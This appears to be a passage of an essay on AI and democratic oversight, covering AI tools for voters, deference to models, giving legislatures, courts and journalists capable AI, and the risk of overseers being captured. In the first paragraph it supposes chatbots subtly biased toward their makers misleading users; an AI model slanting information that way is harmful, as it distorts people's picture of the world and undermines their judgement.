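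AI could also make citizens better informed. A voter could ask a model what a 400-page bill would change, who had lobbied for it and how it differed from an earlier draft. Hadshar hopes for cheap tools that check facts and forecast the effects of policies. Her interviewer doubted that biased tools would fool people, since many already expect a chatbot to favor the company that made it. Hadshar replied that people would abandon an obviously biased system, so slight bias could do more damage.

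Relying on AI for such advice need not be harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, distinguishes deferring to a model from being disempowered by it. Deferring disempowers someone if, for instance, it distorts her picture of the world or leads her to value judgements that aren't really her own. Citizens might reduce this danger by comparing answers from models made by companies with different interests. But if governments and companies kept much better models for themselves, they could still understand events sooner than everyone else.

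### Better AI for legislatures, courts and journalists

Some of Hadshar's proposals don't require the whole public to understand AI. She wants legislatures and courts, not just the executive branch, to have excellent AI systems, and she wants investigative journalists to have the best models available. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, she suggests sharing the most capable systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. She also supports training government AI to obey the law.

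These proposals fit the earlier cases, in which capable intermediaries and an open venue mattered more than what most people knew about the technology. They would also be quicker than educating a whole country. A congressional committee with a strong model could search thousands of contracts for signs that one company was gaining control of military systems, a job that might take its staff years.

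But the model could search only the contracts the committee had. A court with excellent AI would still depend on the evidence lawyers brought, and a journalist would still need documents or sources. Overseers would therefore need access to information as well as to AI. If their model was made by the company they oversee, they would also need a second supplier or an independent way to test it.

Overseers can be captured too. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far better information about reactors than the rest of Congress, and it became one of the industry's closest allies. Giving a few legislators the best AI could produce another committee like it if nobody outside was paying attention. Broad public understanding would help here even if it were shallow. Most voters wouldn't have to follow the committee's work, but they would need to care whether it was independent and notice when trusted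 critics said it wasn't.

Hadshar is wary of drawing too much attention to AI-enabled coups. Vivid warnings could give ambitious people ideas, make each side try to seize power before the other did, or turn safeguards into a party issue. She first wrote a profile about AI-enabled coups, then changed its subject to extreme power concentration, partly because the duller title seemed less likely to start a political fight. But legislators are unlikely to limit their own government's use of AI, or a powerful company's, unless some voters ask them to. Campaigners could ask for specific safeguards, such as access to the best models for Congress's auditors, without publishing a guide to seizing power. If the government later withdrew that access, that would be a clear warning to voters, even if they didn't know what the models were doing.
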